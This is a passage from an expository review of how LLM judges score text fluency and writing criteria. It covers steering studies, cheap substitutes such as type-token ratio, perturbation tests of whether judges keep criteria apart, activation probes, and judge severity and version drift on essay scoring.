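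Perplexity also depends on which model calculates it. Steering changes a model's own probabilities, so a model steered towards carrots might assign even higher probability to its own loops. Macocco and colleagues therefore used a separate model. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), which tests ways to stop models writing toxic text, avoids perplexity because the prompts that provoke such text are unusual enough to raise it by themselves.

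Murugadoss and colleagues found that perplexity predicted human fluency ratings better than any of the judge prompts did, which may seem to conflict with this criticism. The texts probably had different faults. Grammatical errors and odd wording usually make a text harder to predict, so perplexity rises as fluency falls, but a repetitive loop makes the text easier to predict and lowers its perplexity.

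### Fluency and successful steering

The study by Macocco and colleagues, published in June 2026, makes the best case for scoring fluency separately. It compares five ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots or golf:

- Prompting puts an instruction before the request, such as telling the model that it specializes in carrots.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains a small set of added weights on 400 sentences about the concept.
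- ITI trains a classifier to separate activations from texts with and without the concept, then pushes the model's activations in the direction the classifier found.
- CAA averages the difference between the two kinds of activations and adds it at every new token.
- Linear AcT learns a formula that shifts the whole range of activations from texts without the concept towards the range from texts with it.

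The last three are steering methods. Macocco and colleagues applied all five to SmolLM3-3B and to Qwen3 models of three sizes. They used both the base version of each model, which has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version, which has been trained further to follow requests. They tested 60 concepts and, for each combination of concept, method and model, generated 1,000 texts from short requests that did not mention the concept, such as "Tell a story."

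A larger model, OLMo2-32B, then scored every text from 0 to 2 on concept injection (whether the concept appears), instruction following and fluency, with a separate call for each. AxBench's judge explains each score before giving it, but Macocco and colleagues asked for the score first. They found that this order agreed better with human ratings, contrary to the usual argument for putting the explanation first. It also shortened each answer from about 150 tokens to 10, across hundreds of thousands of texts.

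To check the judge, the researchers divided 1,200 of the texts among themselves and scored them under the same instructions, without knowing which method had produced each one. The kappa they report is a weighted version that counts a gap of two points as twice as bad as a gap of one. The results cover 1,188 texts:

| Score | Identical | One point apart | Two points apart | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
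| Concept injection | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

The judge and humans gave identical scores slightly more often for fluency than for concept injection, but kappa is lower for fluency. This is because fluency scores vary less, so two raters would often match by chance. Based on the figures, chance alone would leave an average gap between raters of about 0.44 points for fluency, compared with 0.96 for concept injection.

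Agreement on instruction following was low because of 176 texts that the humans scored 1 and the judge scored 2. In most of these, the model had elaborated on the request without carrying it out. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" might define the word "belief". Apart from these texts, agreement was close to that on the other two scores.

The fluency result is good but limited evidence, because the raters were the researchers who had adapted the rubric. The study shows that the judge applies the rubric much as they do. Readers who had never seen the rubric might put the boundary between scores of 1 and 2 somewhere else.

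In the base models, whenever a steering method reliably produced the concept, fluency and instruction following fell sharply, partly because the text became repetitive. Linear AcT, for example, made SmolLM3 repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA gave the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning produced more of the concept and better prose.

Such a loop keeps repeating the word "carrot", so it would score well if only the concept were graded. Macocco and colleagues also measured how close each text is in meaning to the concept's name, using an automatic score that takes little compute. The "carrots are carrot" loop got 0.60 on this measure, more than the 0.54 for the sensible sentences about vitamin A. Only the fluency and instruction scores show that the method has failed.

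A fluency score is not enough by itself to judge steering. The instruction-tuned models' average fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2 under every steering method, mainly because steering hardly affected them. They kept answering the request well, with little sign of the concept.

The methods' ranking also depended on the task. When the aim was to remove toxic language rather than add a concept, all three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning.

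### Type-token ratio and other cheap substitutes

Macocco and colleagues then looked for a measure that took less compute than the fluency judge but gave the same results. They averaged each measure over the texts from every combination of model and method, including no method, which gave 48 averages. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with the judge's fluency scores. It was low for fluent text and repetitive loops, and high for broken text and original prose. Fine-tuned models produced phrases such as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which are fluent but hard to predict.

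The best substitute was the type-token ratio, with a correlation of 0.81:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

The original library passage has 36 words, 30 of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.83. Two copies of the sentence about being a carrot have 20 words but only six different ones, for a ratio of 0.30. With ten copies, the ratio falls to 0.06.

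The success of such a simple measure suggests that most of the variation in the judge's scores came from repetition. The ratio does not measure grammar or word order. The ungrammatical library passage also scores 0.83, because each wrong verb form replaces one word with another, and its 36 words would get the same score in random order.

Length also affects the ratio, since words such as "the" recur more as a text grows. The instruction-tuned models tended to write shorter texts and also had the highest fluency, which may have strengthened the correlation. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would still work for future steering methods that damage text in subtler ways than causing repetition.

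They also suggest that perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models, though not for judging individual texts. Their own result does not support using it to compare models, because the correlation of 0 comes from averages for whole systems.

Some researchers score fluency with grammar classifiers trained on CoLA, which also take little compute. These classifiers can detect the wrong verb forms that the type-token ratio misses, but they score each sentence separately. "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" is grammatical, so a classifier that accepts it once will accept every copy. It should also accept all three sentences of the stilted library passage.

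### When fluency collapses

Steering studies usually test several strengths, and fluency does not fall evenly as the strength increases. Goyal and colleagues steered two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, away from toxic language. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, some corresponding to recognizable concepts such as profanity. GPT-4o mini graded the fluency of 250 randomly sampled texts on a scale from 0 to 2.

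When Goyal and colleagues steered GPT-2 at every token, its fluency was about normal at the lowest strength, 0.5, but nearly all its texts were non-fluent from 1.5 upwards. Steering only when the input contained toxic language preserved more partly fluent text. Gemma's fluency stayed roughly stable at most settings, although its toxicity fell considerably. The researchers could not tell whether this was because Gemma is the larger model or because its autoencoder has a different design.

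No other score in the study would have revealed GPT-2's collapse. Its toxicity fell almost to zero at the highest strengths, which looks like success, but incoherent text is seldom toxic. Its accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, falling by at most about 6% on any one test. Such tests mostly measure whether a model can pick the right answer, so they reveal little about the prose it writes.

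In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models that generate both text and images. They steered each model along eight pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, at five strengths in each direction. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the fluency of 22,400 steered texts per model. The concept showed most clearly at 0.4 of the maximum strength, where fluency was still about three quarters of its normal level. At higher strengths, fluency collapsed and the concept became less visible.

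The collapse occurred partly because the researchers had chosen each range so that its strongest one or two settings would break the output. The concept peaked before the collapse, so the strongest settings damaged the text without strengthening the concept further. Image quality declined more gradually and was still at about 90% of its normal level at 0.6 of the maximum strength.

"Three quarters of the normal level" can also describe very different results. If the normal average is 2, a steered average of 1.5 could mean that half the texts have slight flaws and score 1, or that a quarter are gibberish and score 0, with the rest perfect in both cases. Reporting the share of texts at each score is useful because researchers need to know the difference when choosing a steering strength. Goyal and colleagues reported these shares, so readers can tell whether a setting produced awkward text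 or gibberish.

Xu and colleagues saw the same trade-off on their 0-to-4 scale. With Qwen2.5-7B, a stronger push generally raised the concept score, but beyond a certain range it noticeably reduced fluency and instruction following. The combined score was highest at moderate strengths.

### Scoring the same text again

A sharp fall in the average score is convincing only if the judge scores consistently. To test this, Goyal and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score the same 250 texts three times. They set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0. Even so, the scores were identical only 87.6% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77.

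Roughly one text in eight got a different score when graded again. This hardly affects an average over 250 texts. If 31 of them changed by one point in the same direction, the average would move by only 0.12, and in practice many of the changes would cancel out. The inconsistency matters more for a single text, because a change from 2 to 1 moves it from "almost perfect" to "noticeable errors".

All 250 texts came from one mild setting on Gemma, so the check does not show how consistent the judge is on badly damaged text. Inconsistency also limits how closely a judge's scores can match other raters' scores.

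### Differences among fluent texts

These rubrics are good at detecting broken text, which is what researchers who study steering need, but they are much less useful when every text is competent. On the 0–2 scale, a plain, correct news summary and a beautifully written one both get 2. In Macocco and colleagues' study, the researchers noticed by reading the texts that the fine-tuned models wrote more ornately than the prompted ones.

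A three-point scale can also fail at the other end of its range. Zeng and colleagues first tried a numeric scale for the quality of their images, and the judge gave nearly every image a 1. They replaced the numbers with the verdicts "intact", "partly broken" and "broken", which helped separate damaged images from sound ones but provide no way to rank the sound ones. Correlations with human ratings also tend to be low when nearly all the scores are the same.

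A scale with more points does not necessarily solve the problem. Anand and colleagues compared three versions of each of five models: the base model, the assistant trained from it, and the same assistant after the researchers removed part of its recognizable AI style. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge scored the assistants 1.69 points higher than the base models, but only 0.76 higher than the altered assistants. One of the researchers scored 60 pairs without knowing which version had written which text, and found smaller gaps of 0.86 and 0.50, with more ties. One person's scores for 20 pairs per comparison can't establish the size of the gaps, but they suggest that the judge exaggerated them.

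Anand and colleagues' prompt for pairwise comparison doesn't let the judge prefer one of two texts that both deserve a 5, though a pairwise comparison could otherwise separate them. The judge must declare a tie when both texts are fully fluent, ignore tiny differences, and name a winner only if that text has the higher score. These rules keep the judge from inventing differences, but also from reporting that one fluent text reads better than another.

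## Whether a judge keeps the criteria apart

Suppose a judge gives the ungrammatical library passage 2 out of 5 for grammar, 2 for fluency and 3 for cohesion. The fluency score may be correct, because many rubrics make grammar part of fluency. The cohesion score looks wrong, because only the verb forms differ from the original passage. The links between the sentences are the same, so cohesion should have stayed at 5.

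A perturbation test can check whether a judge keeps the criteria apart. The test damages one quality of a text, and only the scores whose definitions include that quality should fall. A judge can fail by missing damage that a criterion covers, or by lowering scores that the damage should not affect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats mixing criteria as a problem of discriminant validity, the extent to which scores meant to measure different qualities do so. One possible cause is a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of a text influences scores that should be independent.

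### Eighteen kinds of damage

Hu and colleagues began their 2024 perturbation tests after noticing that, on SummEval, GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion, such as fluency, sometimes correlated better with the experts' ratings of another, such as relevance. Its scores for the four criteria also rose and fell together more than the experts' did, and its written analyses of fluency included comments on other qualities.

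Vague definitions could have caused this, so the researchers read about 300 papers and defined 11 criteria, arranged in a tree. Overall quality covers readability and adequacy. Readability covers simplicity, coherence and fluency, and fluency covers grammar. Adequacy covers informativeness (whether the text contains the information it needs from its source) and faithfulness, which covers contradictions of the source and unsupported additions. Damaging a text's grammar should therefore lower its scores for grammar, fluency, readability and overall quality, and leave the other seven unchanged.

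The 1,000 original texts were news summaries, dialogue summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 wrote or improved most of them, so they scored around 5 before the damage. Simple rules produced four of the 18 kinds of damage, including misspelled words and swapped sentences. GPT-4 produced the other 14 from ten handwritten examples of each.

The judge graded one criterion per call, on a scale of 1 to 5, and wrote a short analysis before each score. The researchers averaged ten answers. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell, out of a possible 4 points, with the most detailed definitions. Bold marks the scores that each kind of damage was meant to lower.

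| Damage | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | **3.65** | **3.27** | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| Wrong verb forms | **2.97** | **2.43** | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Clumsy passives | 0.55 | **0.48** | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Wrong connectives | 0.11 | 0.13 | **0.05** | 0.08 |
| Sentences exchanged | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
| Sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.11** |
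| Fact changed to contradict the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 |

The fall of 3.27 in fluency after misspellings is justified because the definition of fluency lists misspellings among the faults to consider. The fall of 0.61 in informativeness is a mistake because a reader can still recover every fact from "Josh wantts to buy a tablet". The fall of 1.16 in coherence is also a mistake, and it is about a third as large as the fall in grammar.

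GPT-3.5's coherence score fell by only 0.15 when sentences were exchanged and by 0.05 when connectives were wrong, although coherence covers both faults. Misspellings lowered the score almost eight times as much as exchanged sentences did, so a low coherence score from this judge was more likely to mean bad spelling than bad organization. A researcher comparing two systems could wrongly conclude that the one that misspelled more words also organized its texts worse.

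Grammar and fluency were hard to separate in both directions. Clumsy passives are grammatical, but they lowered the grammar score slightly more than the fluency score. Unusual but grammatical word order, as in "Better than Apple are other brands", lowered the grammar score by 1.48 and the fluency score by 1.30. GPT-3.5 would probably have marked down the stilted library passage for grammar too.

The last row of the table shows the most serious failure. In one example, the original summary says Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple, and the damaged version says he thinks Apple is best. The new sentence is just as grammatical, but such changes lowered the grammar score by 2.78, nearly as much as wrong verb forms did. The drop in the informativeness score is easier to justify, because the correct fact is missing.

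To check their expectations, Hu and colleagues showed 40 annotators the original and damaged versions of texts side by side and asked whether one was better or the two were equal, on one criterion at a time. With the detailed definitions, the annotators' most common answer matched the tree 94.4% of the time. One exception was repetition, which the definition of fluency mentions but both the annotators and GPT-3.5 largely ignored.

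This check supports the definitions, but it is a weak comparison between people and the judge because it used only four original texts, and the annotators could see exactly what had changed while the judge graded each text separately. People grading single texts might also let bad spelling affect their coherence scores. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 departed from the definitions, but not that human graders would have followed them better under the same conditions.

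GPT-4, which the researchers tested on a fifth of the texts, was better at lowering the scores that should fall. But it also lowered more of the scores that should have stayed the same, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. On SummEval, its scores were closer to the experts' than GPT-3.5's (an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.52), but its four scores were harder to tell apart. Better agreement with people is therefore not evidence that a judge separates the criteria.

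Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading, did worst on both parts of the test and hardly distinguished the criteria. The researchers suspect this is because the model is small and learned from data that GPT-4 wrote.

### Better instructions helped little

A judge has only the prompt to define each criterion, so the obvious remedy is a better definition. Hu and colleagues tried five levels of detail, from the criterion's name alone to a description of every point on the scale. GPT-3.5 behaved almost the same way with all five. More detail made scores fall further where they should have fallen and made the scores for different criteria somewhat less alike, but it did not reliably reduce the falls that should not have happened.

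The researchers then removed the criterion from the prompt, either putting the word "Aspect" in its place or leaving nothing there. The judge still deducted points for bad grammar and contradictions. This suggests that it had a default way of grading, which it applied whatever criterion the prompt named. The result also fits the finding by Murugadoss and colleagues that a full rubric added little beyond the criterion's name.

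Telling the judge to rely only on the given criterion brought slight and unstable improvements. The researchers also tried three longer procedures:

- The judge first listed the problems relevant to the criterion, then based its score on their severity.
- The judge gave a provisional score, checked whether it had followed the criterion, and revised its answer.
- The prompt included the definitions of other criteria, so that the judge could see where each one ended.

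None of these had a large effect across the board.

Newer work also finds that the criterion has too little effect on judges' verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, and used a language model to rewrite each grading criterion to mean the opposite. The conversation and reply stayed the same, so the verdict should have flipped. It flipped for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA.

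These percentages may exaggerate the problem. Suppose the original criterion is that the reply advises seeing a doctor, and the reversed one is that it advises against seeing one. A reply that mentions no doctor fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. In addition, the HealthBench criteria concern what a reply contains, so the percentages do not show how often a judge would confuse grammar with cohesion.

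*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that detailed instructions made scores for chat replies more consistent from one version of a prompt to another. But consistent scores don't show that a judge keeps the criteria apart, since a judge that deducts a point from cohesion for every misspelling is also consistent.

### What a judge's activations contain

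A judge might distinguish the criteria internally but fail to show this in its scores. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, using two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, each with about 27 billion parameters. Both judges graded all 1,600 SummEval summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate prompt for each criterion. The researchers rounded each expected score to a whole number and recorded the judge's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the score.

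In Gemma, these activations are a list of 5,376 numbers. A single number is hard to interpret because it helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Goyal and colleagues used for steering, converts the list into a longer one, with 16,384 entries for Gemma. For a typical prompt, all but about 45 of these entries are zero. Each entry is a feature, and a feature "fires" when its value is not zero. Because so few features fire at once, it is easier to see which ones are associated with good or bad summaries.

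For each criterion, the researchers looked for features that fired unusually often on summaries with high expert ratings (4 or 5) or low ones (1 to 3). They measured the imbalance with this formula:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p − arcsin √q)

Here p is the share of the feature's firings that fall on high-rated summaries, and q is the share of all summaries with high ratings. For fluency, q is 0.906. If a feature fires on 100 summaries and 80 of them have high ratings, p is 0.80 and h is about −0.30. The negative sign means the feature fires disproportionately on summaries without high ratings. The researchers kept features for which h was above 0.2 or below −0.2 and the imbalance was statistically significant.

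This left 42 to 87 features per criterion in Gemma and 44 to 75 in Qwen. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries, they found only about two to six features, so chance accounts for few of the original ones.

Next, they split the summaries used for this selection into two halves and selected features from each half separately. The two sets overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen when the criterion was the same, compared with 62% and 40% when the criteria differed. The researchers conclude that each criterion has its own set of features, though the sets share many members, especially in Gemma.

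The researchers used the expert ratings to choose the features, which weakens this as evidence that the judge keeps the criteria apart. The experts rated fluency and coherence differently, so the researchers could have picked different features for the two even if the judge's activations were identical under both prompts. A stricter test would be to look for fluency features in the activations from the coherence prompt. If these predicted the fluency ratings as well as the features from the fluency prompt did, the judge would have the relevant information about the summary whichever criterion the prompt named.

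The features also do not correspond to recognizable ideas such as "broken sentence". Automatically written descriptions of Gemma's features mostly refer to things like numbers, currency and computer code. Gemma's features chosen for fluency predicted the fluency ratings barely better (alpha 0.558) than the combined set for all four criteria (alpha 0.553).

### Separate scores, grouped differently

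Haldar and colleagues also treated a judge's scores for two criteria as if they came from two raters and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between them. A high alpha means the judge gave similar scores for both criteria. Averaged over the six pairs of criteria, alpha was 0.10 for Gemma, 0.06 for Qwen and 0.05 for the median of the experts' ratings, compared with 0.45 for the crowdworkers. By this measure, the judges kept the criteria about as separate as the experts did.

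But the judges grouped the criteria differently. The experts' ratings for coherence and relevance were similar (alpha 0.52), as were those for consistency and fluency (0.43), while all the other pairs had slightly negative alphas. Gemma's most similar pair was coherence and fluency, at 0.53, compared with −0.17 for the experts. Its least similar pair was consistency and fluency, at −0.42. Qwen's consistency scores differed from its scores for the other three criteria, which were weakly related to each other (0.23 to 0.28).

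Coherence and fluency are the pair of criteria that matters most when grading the writing itself, and both judges scored them more similarly than the experts did. This could be a milder form of the confusion in GPT-3.5.

Alpha has a drawback here because it counts constant gaps between scores as disagreement. The experts gave most summaries full marks for fluency but not for coherence, which alone lowers their alpha for this pair. Hu and colleagues used ordinary correlations, which ignore such gaps, and found that the judges' scores were too closely related. The two studies tested different models with different statistics, so they do not show that newer judges are free of this problem.

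The newer study also used ordinary system outputs, so some of the overlap between scores could come from the summaries themselves, as in the 2006 summarization contest. A damage test on Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 would settle whether one quality affects the score for another.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) treats the halo question as unresolved for essays too, though it found no credible evidence that its 12 judges showed more halo than trained people.

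### The gap between activations and fluency scores

Haldar and colleagues then trained probes on 1,280 summaries to predict the experts' ratings from the selected features, and tested them on the other 320. The table shows how closely the judges' scores and the probes' predictions agree with the median expert rating, measured by alpha.

| Criterion | Gemma: score | Gemma: probe | Qwen: score | Qwen: probe |
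|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though the differences for relevance were small enough to be due to chance. The gap was by far the largest for fluency, where the judges' scores agreed with the experts' less than expected by chance, but the probes made fairly good predictions from the activations behind those scores.

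Much of this gap arises because the judges usually scored fluency lower than the experts did. The median expert rating for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma gave the same score as the experts to only 13% of the summaries and Qwen to 25%. The judges' unrounded scores still agreed somewhat with the experts' ranking of the summaries, with rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.30.

The rubric may have contributed. It tells the judge to look for formatting problems and capitalization errors, and the SummEval summaries are entirely in lower case. A judge that followed the rubric literally would mark down nearly all of them. The experts seem to have ignored the missing capitals, since they gave most of the summaries full marks.

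The probes had another advantage over the judges in that they were trained on expert ratings. To allow for this, the researchers trained a similar model on only the probabilities that each judge gave to the scores 1 to 5. This raised the alpha for fluency to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so training on the expert ratings closed about 80% of Gemma's gap and 70% of Qwen's. The remaining gap suggests that the activations contain some information about fluency that the score does not reflect.

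The researchers point out that their evidence is correlational. A probe can find information that the judge never uses to choose a score. To show that a feature matters, they would have to change it and see whether the score changed. They also reported probes for only one layer of each model, at one token.

The probes may also have learned to recognize which program wrote a summary, since the same 16 programs appear in the training and test sets. When the researchers tried to predict the ratings from 13 surface measurements, such as sentence length and punctuation, no alpha exceeded 0.14. Simple stylistic clues are therefore an unlikely explanation, but subtler ones remain possible.

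Such a probe could help a researcher tell whether a low score reflects a bad summary or a badly calibrated judge. It needs expert ratings of similar texts and access to the model's activations, so it cannot readily replace the score.

### One call for each criterion

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can only partly stop a judge from confusing them. Hu and colleagues used separate calls, and GPT-3.5 still lowered its grammar score when a fact was wrong, so the text alone was enough to cause the confusion.

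Using a separate call for each criterion also seems to have little effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this in September in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. The judges graded 1,021 texts, such as essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, from nine collections with human judgements. They graded each text twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

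There were 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each collection. Accuracy, the share of scores that matched the human label, clearly changed in only four. With the whole rubric, Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 percentage points on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. Luna lost 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on assistants' replies. The difference was reliably under 5 points in 16 comparisons, and the other seven were inconclusive.

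The ELLIPSE results include a warning for anyone interested in cohesion. These are Luna's accuracies for four of the six traits:

| Trait | Separate calls | Whole rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 44.6% | 32.6% |
| Syntax | 13.2% | 30.6% |
| Vocabulary | 12.0% | 26.0% |
| Phraseology | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Luna's average accuracy improved, but its cohesion scores became less accurate. The four accuracies also moved closer together, as they might if the judge had formed one impression of the essay and applied it to every trait. A simpler possible explanation is that Luna was too strict with separate calls and less strict with the whole rubric. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the accuracy figures alone.

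Individual scores changed more than the averages. Luna gave a different answer for 24.3% of the text-criterion pairs when it read the whole rubric. Some of this was inconsistency, since repeating identical whole-rubric calls on a sample changed 13.8% of its answers. On that sample, switching between the two methods changed about 9.5 percentage points more answers than repetition did. The figure was similar for DeepSeek (10.3) and smaller for Gemini (3.5). The choice of method therefore affects individual texts' scores, even where overall accuracy stays about the same.

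In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with older models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B scored 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. They scored each review out of 10 on nine criteria, including grammar, coherence and cohesion. The researchers tried putting all nine criteria in one prompt, asking about them one at a time in the same conversation, and using a separate prompt for each.

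Separate prompts generally gave the best agreement with human assessors, but the three methods produced fairly similar scores. The models agreed with people comparatively well on grammar but poorly on cohesion, which the rubric describes as the use of connectors. Their cohesion scores were consistently more than a point away from the human ones, and separating the prompts did not solve that problem.

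The written comments changed much more. With all nine criteria in one prompt, GPT-4o identified an average of 2.1 problems per comment. With a separate prompt for each criterion, it identified 6.1, and its comments more often pointed to a particular part of the review or offered a correction. But the models gave each score before its comment, so in a separate prompt the extra detail could not affect the score. This may be why the comments improved so much more than the scores.

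Judging each criterion in a separate call raises the cost by less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many calls to judge criteria separately as to judge whole rubrics (5,003 compared with 1,021), but the cost was only 1.8 times as high for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as high for DeepSeek. Most of the cost was for the judges' reasoning and answers, which they had to produce for every criterion either way. Some providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every call.

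At that price, separate calls are a reasonable default for a researcher who needs detailed comments or wants to prevent one score from influencing the next. The researcher still has to damage some texts and grade them again to find out whether the scores are separate. A useful summary is the fall in a score that should not change, divided by the fall in the score for the damaged quality. For GPT-3.5's coherence scores after misspellings, this ratio is 1.16 / 3.65, or about 0.32. It would be close to 0 for a judge that kept the two criteria apart.

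## Strictness, drift and misplaced preferences

A judge can distinguish grammar from cohesion and still be too strict about both. Examination boards check human markers for severity (whether one marker is harsher than another), halo effects, and drift (whether a marker's standards change over time). In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli ran the same checks on LLM judges.

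### Twelve judges, 2,377 essays

The audit used two public collections of student essays. The 977 Portuguese essays were practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Each has five scores from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The 1,400 English essays came from a 2012 competition in automated scoring. The 12 judges were six Claude models, three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and one Qwen model. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, without written analysis. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only the other eleven scored the English essays.

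On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points. The other ten judges fell in between, all averaging below the human scores. Divided evenly among the five criteria, the gap is about 44 points per criterion, more than a full step on the scale.

A constant gap between two judges' scores does not affect how well each judge correlates with the human scores. The judges' correlations were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of 0.53, but their average scores were about 149 points apart.

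The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and the collection doesn't record who gave them, so it's uncertain which judge has the right standard. This doesn't affect the gaps between judges. The English essays provide a better comparison because two trained people scored each one. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Comparing the highest and lowest of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the difference, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large.

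A judge's strictness also depends on the prompt. Rewording the English rubric made more than a fifth of the pairs of judges swap places in the order from lenient to strict, while rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order. Asking for one overall grade instead of five scores made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

Severity can also vary with the quality of the text. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below them for the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is a statistical effect, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that a generous marker overrated, and almost any second marker would score those lower.

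To remove that effect, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. The judges still favoured weak essays over strong ones in two of the four sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth, which contained long narratives, showed the opposite.

Students wrote all these essays, so applying the results to machine-written text is an inference. The SummEval results of Haldar and colleagues give it some support, because their two judges also gave much lower fluency scores than the experts did. But machine-written texts often vary less in quality than student essays, and the gaps could be quite different in size.

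### When the judge changes version

If a researcher graded a summarization system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and again a few months later with Sonnet 4.6, the average score on the ENEM scale would fall by about 133 points even if the system had not changed. The same proportional drop on a scale of 1 to 5 would be about half a point, enough to hide a real improvement.

All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance could explain. In this table, a positive shift means the newer version was more lenient. Weighted kappa measures agreement with the human scores on the five criteria.

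| Version change | Shift in average total | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

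The correlations stayed level or rose slightly, so a researcher who monitored only correlation would have seen nothing wrong. Sunkavalli had predicted that kappa would stay level too, but it clearly changed in four of the five cases. Even so, a researcher can't tell from a change in kappa whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

The shifts had no common direction, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. All the judges ran on Amazon's servers, so changes in the software around a model may have contributed to some of the shifts. A researcher who runs a saved copy of an open model can avoid changes to both the model and the software.

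Severity matters less when the same version of the same judge grades every system in a comparison. If the judge takes half a point off every text, the difference between two systems stays the same. Correcting for severity is necessary when a score is compared with a fixed pass mark, or when the scores come from different judges or versions.

Severity also had little visible effect on which judge agreed best with people. Sunkavalli corrected every judge's severity and re-ranked them by kappa, but no change in the ranking was larger than chance could produce. The test could detect only differences of about 0.11 or more, so smaller effects remain possible.

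### Repeated scoring

Averaging several answers from the same judge makes a score steadier. The audit measured this with a statistic called dependability:

dependability = V(essays) / (V(essays) + V(repeats) / k)

Here V(essays) is the variance between essays, V(repeats) is the variance between repeated scores of the same essay, and k is the number of repeats. In the audit, V(essays) averaged 13,716 and V(repeats) averaged 1,877, which gives a dependability of 0.88 for one call and 0.96 for three. Nine of the 12 judges reached the audit's target of 0.80 with one call, and the other three needed two.

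The dependability formula contains no human scores, so a judge that marked every essay exactly 200 points too low every time would have a perfect dependability of 1. Averaging a judge's scores removes random error but not severity.

The temperature setting of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the random variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Lowering it to 0 moved no judge's average by more than 9 points in 1,000. A researcher can therefore get steadier scores without paying for more calls, but the judge will be as strict as before.

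Even when three scores were averaged, the LLM judges were mostly less accurate than a second person. On three of the four English essay sets, the two trained people's scores were closer to each other than the best judge's scores were to theirs. On one of these sets, the typical gap was 3.54 points between the best judge and the people, and 1.88 between the two people. The best judge did slightly better than the people on the set of long narratives, with a typical gap of 2.63 points against their 2.74.

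### A halo result that reversed

Similar scores alone do not show halo, so the audit used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. It then measured halo as the correlation between the prediction errors for different criteria. For example, the model might predict 120 for both grammar and organization when a judge gives 160 for both. If the judge's scores for the two criteria repeatedly fall on the same side of the predictions, the errors correlate.

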